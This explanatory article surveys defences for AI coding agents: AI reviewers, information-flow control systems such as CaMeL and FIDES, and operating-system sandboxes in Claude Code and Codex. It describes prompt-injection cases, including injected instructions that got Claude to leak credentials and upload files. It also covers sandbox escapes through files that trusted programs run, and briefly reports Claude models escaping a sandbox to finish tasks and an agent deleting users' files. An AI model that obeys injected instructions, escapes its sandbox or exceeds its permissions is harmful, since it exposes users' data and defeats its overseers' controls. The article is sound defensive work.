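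The sandbox and Auto-review don't protect users who turn them off. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files by mistake. The deletions happened most often in sessions with full access, where both safeguards were off.

### Should one model judge another?

A reviewer built from the same kind of model as the agent may share its weaknesses. Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two have different jobs. The agent has to finish the task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. This argument works well for overeagerness but less well for honest mistakes. If a database has a misleading name, both models may mistake it for a test copy. No published test measures how often the two make the same mistake.

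A more practical objection is that the reviewer judges a command without seeing the code it runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode. The test used a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this isn't the error rate of Anthropic's own setup. Even with different models, though, the classifier still wouldn't receive the tool's code.

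Making the reviewer stricter doesn't solve this. A reviewer that read the whole dialogue reduced the harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the same model had to predict the command's effects first, harm fell to 3.9% and the share of twins blocked didn't change.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs the command in a copy of the workspace with no network access, then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the twins. In Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewing model as in the auto mode test, Caper reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. It took about as long to decide as the same reviewer without the report. But Caper can't undo effects outside the workspace, and the tests included no attacker who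 knew about it. A tool that detects the trial run could delay its harmful actions until afterward.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He also wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. For example, he doubts that any version could stop an attack in which the agent follows a project's instructions and runs a malicious software package. As in Wu and colleagues' tasks, the command is ordinary and the harm is in code that the reviewer hasn't read.

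Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says that auto mode is a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks each command. OpenAI says that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Both companies argue that without an AI reviewer, most users would click through the approval prompts or turn them off. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on the reviewer's judgement.

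## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

An AI reviewer often has to guess where a piece of data came from. Information-flow control records the origin instead. Software labels each piece of data by origin or secrecy, keeps the label attached as the agent copies and changes the data, and checks the label before the agent sends the data or acts on it.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

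The method is much older than AI agents. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, modelled a computer system as a set of objects, such as files and program variables, each with a security class. A flow relation, written A → B, means that information in class A may move into class B. A combining operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. If a program computes a value from objects *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and stores it in object *b*, the step is secure only if

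class(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*)

If the only classes are public and secret, data that combines both is secret, and the only forbidden flow is from secret to public. Classes can also be sets. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to objects whose class includes both.

Denning showed that under reasonable assumptions the classes form a lattice, in which any two classes have a single least restrictive class that covers both. She also showed that a sequence of steps is secure if every step is. This is consistent with the earlier proof that a check without memory can't enforce a rule against sending after reading. Here the labels provide the memory, because the label on the data at each step depends on the steps before it.

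Denning's model covers only secrecy, but the same mathematics works for trust. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted. When an agent combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result, so readers {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} become {B, C}. The result is trusted only if both inputs were.

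The software checks these labels just before a tool call. If the call sends data, every recipient must be among the permitted readers. If the call has serious consequences, such as a payment, the decision to make it must be based on trusted data.

### A confidential file, a summary and an upload

Suppose only Ana and Ben may read a company's pay file, and Ana asks an agent to compare it with salaries elsewhere.

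| Step | Who may read the data | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the pay file | Ana, Ben | Yes |
| It reads a web page about salaries | Everyone | No |
| A model summarises both | Ana, Ben | No |
| The agent saves the summary as `notes.txt` | Ana, Ben | No |
| It asks to upload `notes.txt` to a public website | Ana, Ben | No |

The software blocks the upload because anyone can read the website, but only two people may read the file. A command filter would allow the upload, because uploading some notes is not suspicious in itself. If the agent asked to email the summary to Ben instead, the secrecy check would pass. The trust label would still matter later, for instance if the agent tried to take a bank account number from the summary.

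Renaming the file doesn't remove the label, because the label is attached to the data rather than the name. Translating the summary, compressing it or converting it to another format doesn't remove the label either, because output from labelled input gets the same label whatever it looks like. Information-flow control only has to record that a transformation took place, whereas a disguise detector has to recognise what the transformation did to the text. *AOHP* (2026), which builds this tracking into the system software that an agent runs on, also uses the labels as an audit trail, so a reviewer can see which source's data reached which destination.

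All of this depends on tracking every transformation. If a program copies the pay file where the tracker can't observe it, the copy has no label, and later checks will treat it as public.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies these ideas to agents that face prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places CaMeL in the line of research that began with Denning. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain how CaMeL works and then extend it.

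CaMeL uses two language models, following a design Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads emails, web pages or other outside data. The quarantined model reads that data, but it has no tools and only extracts the items the program specifies. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

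Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at three o'clock. The plan has three steps: read the messages in a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and send the message to that address. An attacker who posts an instruction in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the post. The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, and the message would go to a stranger.

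CaMeL addresses this second problem with labels that list each value's sources and permitted readers. Just before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy could block any address that came from the channel. But it would also block Bob's real address, since both addresses have the same label, so the user would have to supply or confirm it.

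CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, also checks the whole plan before anything runs. Suppose an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects the gap before the plan runs and has the planner repair it. It can even check that the plan eventually closes every incident ticket it opens. Schneider's monitors can't enforce a rule like that because they have only the actions so far, not the whole plan. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

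CaMeL's guarantee was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that it doesn't hold when agents call other agents, unless the agents pass the labels along with the data.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual test for these defences, simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 harmless tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. It scores whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

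*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (29.9%), while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL completed about the same share under attack (31.0%), so its design prevents it from completing some tasks even when nobody is attacking. The 29.9% may be too low, because CaMeL had to be adapted somewhat for the test and a competitor has little reason to tune it well.

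Other groups also found large drawbacks to CaMeL. *AgentSys* (2026), another competitor, reported that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens and its own system used 3.25 million. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models, agents completed fewer harmless tasks with CaMeL than with any other defence.

Part of the reason is that some tasks can't be planned without reading the data. An agent told to do everything on a to-do list has to read the list first. CaMeL's plans can contain branches, but only ones the planner wrote beforehand. Costa and colleagues found that about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

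AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, which makes many defences look stronger than they are. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked effective. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% when they adapted the attacks. Zero successes in 629 attempts is therefore weak evidence by itself. If somebody has written the right policies, CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence, because rewording an injected instruction changes neither the plan nor the label.

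### FIDES and its successors

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example to forward an email. It can also read the variable's contents, but FIDES then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted.

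FIDES offers a compromise between these two options. The planner can ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an injected instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it.

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding the data, as FIDES does even with its policy checks turned off, reduced that number to 21. With the checks on, no injections succeeded, once the researchers had removed cases that AgentDojo misjudged.

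Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent without checks completed 84.3% of harmless tasks, and FIDES completed 50.0%. The paper's headline gain of 8% compares FIDES with an ordinary agent under the same checks, which completed 41.9%. A company that has no such checks today should expect its agent to complete fewer tasks after adopting FIDES.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary agents are scored as if a person were available to approve their actions. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that has to ask before every consequential action and gets no answer completes only 24.3% of tasks, while FIDES completes 50.1%. Their system, PRUDENTIA, completes 59.1%. It adds to FIDES a planner that knows the labels and policies, so it can avoid steps that the software would refuse.

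With a newer model, o4-mini, and a person available to approve actions, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals to get through the benchmark, while FIDES needed 36.8. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks. Fewer prompts should mean less approval fatigue, though the experiment involved no real users.

Hiding data can even help an agent finish its work. On WASP, a test for agents that use a web browser, the attacks often distracted the ordinary agent from its task. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 25.0% of the tasks on a simulated Reddit site, while PRUDENTIA completed 58.3% and needed no approvals. However, the tasks were easy to plan in advance because they consisted of posting a comment or voting for a post.

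*SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control to agents that keep data from one request to the next. In its tests on single requests, adding flow control to an agent that already planned before acting reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero, but also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. That is a large loss in completed tasks for stopping so few attacks, although testing with fixed attacks probably understates the benefit.

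| System | How it plans | Harmless tasks completed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Writes the whole plan before reading data | 29.9% | *SecureClaw* |
| FIDES | One step at a time, with untrusted data hidden | 50.1% | Kolluri and colleagues |
| PRUDENTIA | As FIDES, but knows the labels and policies | 59.1% | Kolluri and colleagues |
| SPA | Plans first and can reuse stored data | 29.0% | *SPA* |

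Only the two middle rows are directly comparable, because the other tests used different setups. Another system, ROPE, accepts a sensitive argument only if it can trace the value to the user. ROPE lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points in tests by Ma and colleagues, but some of those researchers also developed it.

### Labels that spread

Denning described systems in which an object's class could rise but never fall, so more and more data becomes restricted. Language models make this worse because it is hard to establish which parts of the input influenced a model's answer, and the safe assumption is that all of them did. If an agent reads the pay file and later writes a public announcement, the announcement gets the pay file's label even if it mentions nobody's pay. The EXPOSED state in the read-then-send automaton has the same problem. Keeping data in variables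 slows the spread, because data that the planner never reads can't affect what it writes.

Tracing influence more precisely would help, but a tracker that misses a real influence lets secrets out, and one that reports false influences blocks ordinary work. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) provides 400 test cases for such trackers. In half of them, the untrusted data reaches or influences a later action. The influence may pass through a model's rewording, a choice the agent makes or a later session.

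Someone eventually has to remove a label. For example, the combining rule labels the company's average salary as secret because it comes from the pay file, even if the company wants to publish it. Lowering a secrecy label is called declassification, and marking untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. No combining rule can make these decisions, because they depend on what the company wants to reveal and whom it trusts.

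PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because they think the right answer depends too much on the situation. Instead, the user is asked to approve each disclosure.

One endorsement also covers anything an attacker has hidden among the ten jobs. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice, but volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study often approved unsafe requests. If a person endorses something by mistake, the software will enforce the wrong label.

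Allowing a restricted answer in FIDES is also a decision to release a little information. One yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 of them can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2²⁰). A policy that allows such answers should therefore limit how many the agent can get about the same secret.

### Leaks through choices

Data can also leak without being copied, which Denning calls an implicit flow. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* starts at 1 and is still 1 afterwards, anyone who sees *b* can tell that *a* wasn't 0, even though the program didn't run the assignment.

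An agent creates an implicit flow whenever its next action depends on a secret. Suppose an agent books a large meeting room only if a confidential list of redundancies has more than 50 names. Anyone who can see the room calendar learns something about the list's length, even though the agent copied no names from it.

FIDES restricts direct flows of data but not these indirect ones. Preventing both would require enforcing a hyperproperty, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive because it would effectively ban nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. Their compromise seems sensible for most companies, since one choice usually reveals much less than a copied file. It is less suitable if an outsider can watch the agent make thousands of choices.

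Untrusted data can also influence an agent's choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the adapted system kept up to 57% of leading agents' performance. Misleading content on the screen couldn't add steps to the plan, but it could affect which of the planned branches the agent took. Policies on arguments were little help, because a policy can check the recipient of an email, but the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do.

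### When the agent has a general shell

A shell command is nearly as hard to interpret as a click. If the agent runs a script, software that tracks tool calls can label the command and its output but can't detect which files the script opened or which servers it contacted.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files and make connections. A process that reads a labelled file acquires the label and passes it to the programs it starts and the files it writes. The kernel can then block a labelled process from contacting a forbidden address. This works for scripts as well as direct commands. It slowed a replay of agents' work by 1.9% and heavier computing by up to 8.4%.

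Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with FIDES and two simpler checks on 190 coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. The other three each detected 34% to 40%, and almost none of those hidden inside a harmless-looking helper program. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, a defense against prompt injection, because many of the rules covered other things, such as running tests before saving a version of the code. ActPlane also mishandled 18 of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules, mostly because a language model had translated the rules too broadly.

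The kernel can't observe what a program does with data in its own memory, so it has to label everything the program writes after reading the pay file. Labels therefore spread faster than with narrow tools, particularly when an agent searches whole folders. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process without the old labels, but this is safe only if no secret goes into the new process.

The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES survive the move to a general shell to different degrees:

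| With a fixed set of tools | With a general shell |
|---|---|
| Untrusted data can't add steps to the plan | True of the planned commands, but not of what a script does when it runs |
| Each value carries its own sources | Lost inside programs; the kernel can label only whole processes, files and connections |
| Secret data can't go to people who may not read it | Holds for direct flows if the kernel tracks the data and checks every way out, but blocks more harmless traffic |
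| A payment needs a trusted recipient and amount | Lost, unless the agent can pay only through a separate tool |

The first row is the most problematic for coding agents, because running a project's tests gives control to whoever wrote them, even if the planner has read no untrusted text.

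## Sandboxes that limit what a command can do

When a developer's agent runs a project's tests, the developer has to trust whoever wrote them, even if a filter carefully checks the command that starts them. A sandbox reduces the need for that trust. The operating system blocks every program the agent starts from accessing certain files and network connections, so malicious tests can do only what the sandbox permits.

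### Rules on requests instead of words

To read a disk or use the network, a program has to send the kernel a request called a system call. When an agent runs a command that prints a file, the shell starts a program, the program makes a system call to open the file, and the kernel checks whether the process is allowed to open it. If a sandbox rule forbids it, the kernel returns an error and the program never receives the contents.

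A sandbox rule that restricts access to a file applies however the command is worded. A denylist needs a pattern for every program that can print the file, but these programs all have to open it through the kernel, so one sandbox rule covers them and any script the agent writes. Disguising the command doesn't help, because the shell finishes rewriting it before the program tries to open the file.

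*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) states the guarantee of one such sandbox formally. Let *P* be a process and everything it starts, *W* the folder it may change, and *R* the folders it may only read. Then

writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*, reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*, net(*P*) = ∅

In words, the process can write only in *W*, read only in *W* and *R*, and make no network connections.

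These limits hold for any number of commands. If each command can write only in *W*, splitting a goal into harmless-looking steps doesn't let the agent write anywhere else. This is true only while the policy stays the same. If a user lets one command read a secret file and a later one use the network, the first can save a copy in *W* and the second can send it.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a sandbox from blocking file deletion, because the kernel only has to recognise a delete request when it arrives, not predict whether a program will ever make one. But most sandbox rules don't track earlier requests, so they are no better than per-call checks at enforcing a rule against sending data after reading a secret.

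### What sandboxes are made of

Operating systems provide several mechanisms for applying such rules, and most sandboxes combine them.

| Mechanism | What it can restrict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock (Linux) | Folders a process may read or change, and some network ports | Which server a process contacts; some kinds of traffic |
| seccomp (Linux) | Kinds of system call a process may make | Which file a permitted call names |
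| Container | The files, processes and network that a group of programs can see | Flaws in the kernel it shares with the host |
| Virtual machine | Access to anything outside a simulated computer with its own kernel | Folders and connections the user shares with it |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, connections and system services, according to a profile | Anything the profile's author forgot, if it allows by default |

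Developers often choose a sandbox for its speed. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) report that a Docker container takes about 300 milliseconds to start and a small virtual machine about 100. Bubblewrap, which gives a process its own restricted view of a Linux system, takes about 30. Wang and Zheng's own sandbox, which uses Landlock and seccomp, takes about 6. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay on each one adds up. Wang and Zheng still recommend a virtual machine when hostile customers might share a computer, because their sandbox can't protect against a flaw in the kernel.

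Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) catalogued the mistakes in security tools that intercept system calls, and Wang and Zheng designed their software to avoid two of them. One is the argument race, in which a supervising program reads and approves the file name in a request, but another part of the sandboxed program changes the name before the kernel reads it. This is again a gap between check and use, but it lasts only a tiny fraction of a second. The other mistake is to overlook an indirect path to a resource, for example through another program that has more access.

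To avoid the race, Wang and Zheng have the kernel enforce fixed rules. When approval of a network connection depends on its destination, their supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. It refuses any request it can't handle safely. The sandbox passed all ten of their tests of forbidden and permitted actions, which confirms that the rules work but is weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

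### The limits in Claude Code and Codex

Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can change files in the project folder and temporary folders but can't use the network, and Codex asks for approval to exceed these limits. If the folder isn't under version control, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux.

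In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't run directly on Windows. Like Codex, it uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, and its limits on writing are similar. Commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each server's name against a list of allowed servers. The list starts empty, and the user or auto mode's classifier normally decides whether to allow a new server.

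Claude Code's default for reading is much looser. Commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files as protected. If they don't, only the network limit keeps those secrets on the machine, and each server the user approves weakens it.

Both products also make certain files inside the project read-only. Claude Code protects several kinds of files, including its own settings, the files a shell runs at startup and the scripts Git runs automatically. Codex protects its own settings and the project's Git folder. Without this protection, a command could change the instructions that a program outside the sandbox later follows.

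Because the sandbox limits the damage, the software can run most commands without asking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, though it doesn't describe how the company measured this. At that rate, a user would answer 16 prompts instead of 100. If they took as long on each one as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took on the detailed prompts, they would spend about ten minutes instead of an hour. The remaining prompts also deserve more attention, since they tend to concern commands that need more access than the sandbox allows.

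### One project and one package server

Suppose Dana asks an agent to update a library in a weather app, whose project folder is inside Dana's home folder. Dana's policy lets commands change the project, read the system's programs, and contact one server that supplies free code packages. Commands can't read or change anything else in the home folder.

| What a command tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
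| Download the new library | Works |
| Run the app's tests and save the results in the project | Works |
| Read Dana's login keys in the home folder | Refused |
| Delete Dana's photos | Refused |
| Send the app's code to a stranger's website | Refused |
| Delete the app's code | Works |
| Add a security flaw to the app | Works |
| Publish the app's code on the package server, if it accepts uploads | Works |

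As long as the sandbox enforces its limits and nothing outside it acts for the agent, the three refused outcomes are impossible, even if the agent is confused, falls for a prompt injection, runs a malicious test or splits the job into small steps.

In a February 2026 exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Dana's policy would have blocked Claude both from reading the credentials and from connecting to the server. Anthropic argues that only limits on the environment are reliable in such a case, because the instruction came from the user and looked legitimate. This may be slightly overstated, since auto mode's classifier is also meant to block such leaks, though it can miss some.

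Dana's policy gives the project itself much less protection. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known scope caused harm outside the project folder. A sandbox that perfectly protected everything outside the project would not have helped in the other 58%.

The new library from the package server could also be malicious. The sandbox would confine it during the agent's tests, but not when Dana later runs the finished app outside the sandbox.

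Anthropic learned about the risk of permitted connections from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that has to be able to reach Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on its list of approved servers. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. It now advises developers to treat approving a server as permission to use every function it offers.

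Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may also be able to reach servers that aren't on the list of allowed servers, because Claude Code's proxy relies on the server name that the program supplies and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Companies that need a firmer limit can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

### Exceptions

A sandbox strict enough to stop harm will also stop some ordinary work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 41 of its 290 reports partly to sandboxes that were poorly suited to the task. Some blocked test suites or builds, and others exposed files, which the agent then damaged. Agents often offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox, and the study found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

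Claude Code can offer to retry a command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user or the classifier decides whether to allow the retry. But Anthropic says that if a saved allow rule matches the command, the rule also approves the retry, with no prompt. A developer who once chose "don't ask again" may therefore have given that command permission to run outside the sandbox. A strict mode removes the option to retry.

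Users can also list programs that should always run outside the sandbox, such as Docker, which doesn't work inside Claude Code's. These exceptions match the text of the command, so they bring back the problems of an allowlist. Anthropic warns that a listed program may act on a project file that the agent can rewrite beforehand. OpenAI makes similar exceptions for its own staff, letting common harmless commands, such as those that view proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval (OpenAI, 2026). Narrow rules like these are a reasonable compromise, but they depend on somebody knowing everything that each command can do.

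A sandbox may also cover less than its user thinks. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, which is another case of failing open. Administrators can make it refuse to start instead. A working sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own file tools, the user's hooks and any local tool servers run outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox no longer protects completely if the agent can reach helpers like these. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or a similar enclosure.

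Codex has a full-access mode that removes both the file and the network limits. OpenAI suggests using it inside a container that already provides isolation. OpenAI warns that even there, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

### Files that other programs trust

In July 2026 the security firm Pillar Security disclosed seven flaws in four coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed instructions in it, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

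Editors, Git and other tools read settings in the project folder that determine which programs they start. They treat those settings as the developer's own, which was reasonable when only people wrote them. The settings are an indirect path of the kind that Garfinkel described 23 years earlier.

| Product | General cause | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (three flaws) | Programs outside the sandbox acted on project files the agent could change | Fixed, two of them in version 3.0.0 |
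| Codex | An allowlist approved a command by its name, without considering its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Agents could reach a background service with much wider access | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The sandbox profile allowed anything it didn't forbid | Severity downgraded |
| Antigravity | The editor acted on project settings the agent had written | Severity downgraded |

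Google, which makes Antigravity, accepted both reports as valid but judged the flaws hard to exploit, because a developer would first have to trust a poisoned project or fall for a trick. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google didn't patch them. The attacks do require such a mistake, but that requirement isn't very hard to meet, since developers often open strangers' projects.

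Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". Without a sandbox, the agent could have done the same damage directly, rather than relying on an outside program to act on its files. (Pillar also sells a product that watches for this sort of handoff.) They give sound advice, though, recommending that helper programs run under the same limits as the agent and that the user approve any change to files that can start a program.

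Claude Code and Codex make such files read-only, which blocks the cases somebody has anticipated. But a list of protected files is a denylist, so it has to include every file that any program on the developer's computer might take instructions from. Installing a new editor extension can make the list incomplete. It is safer for the agent to work on a separate copy of the project, which the developer's own tools don't open until somebody has reviewed the changes.

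The timing of the user's consent also matters. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's files run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user agrees before it reads the project's settings.

Flaws in the isolation mechanism itself seem to be less common. Anthropic says that the standard components in its products have been dependable and that the failures were in parts it built itself. It has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so a sandbox has to withstand escape attempts by the agent as well as by an attacker.

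### Limiting what the steps add up to

A sandbox permits some harm, and one way to limit how much accumulates is to delete the environment after each session. When Claude runs code for a user of claude.ai, Anthropic puts the code in a container on its own servers, and the container's files last for a single session. Any setting the agent changes is lost when the session ends, so an attacker can't prepare a step in one session and use it in the next.

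The useful results still have to leave the container, and they can contain a malicious change. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and an injected instruction in those notes would return in each new session. Isolation can also interfere with oversight. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

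Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do on other computers, which a local sandbox doesn't control. In the web version of Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent gets a Git credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch, then adds the real credential and passes the request on. The agent can't overwrite another branch this way, however many commands it runs, and the sandbox holds no real credential to steal. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex provides secrets while it installs a project's software and removes them before the agent starts work.

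A narrow credential restricts the kind of action but not necessarily the amount. A company that gives an agent read-only access to its customer database still needs a counter to limit how many records the agent fetches in total.

The remaining approach is to make actions reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also saves the state after each command, so the agent can examine what the command did and return to an earlier point. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, agents took the changes to be part of the job, but the user could still review them before they took effect. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed the user less often.

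This suits cases where harm builds up over many steps, because the user reviews the combined result and nobody has to judge each command in advance. But it replaces dozens of prompts with one long review, and an inattentive user could approve the result too.

Undoing mistakes may also help agents finish their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return both the project's files and their own conversation to an earlier point, with a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, two models completed more with this method than when they carried on, started again or had a safety model check each action first. The experiment measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show which method prevents more harm.

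None of these systems can take back what has left the computer. YoloFS asks the user before a program reads sensitive files because nobody can undo a leak. In its study, 40% of the incidents with a known outcome caused damage that the user could not repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to reverse an agent's actions, and even fewer could reverse effects on outside systems such as payments.

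*Parallax* (2026) recommends that a person approve outside actions that can't be undone, which is more practical if the sandbox has already removed most of the other prompts. Wang and Zheng suggest that outgoing network requests, like held-back changes, wait until the user accepts the agent's work. That would work for an email, which can usually wait an hour, but not for a request to Dana's package server, because the agent needs the library before it can run the tests.
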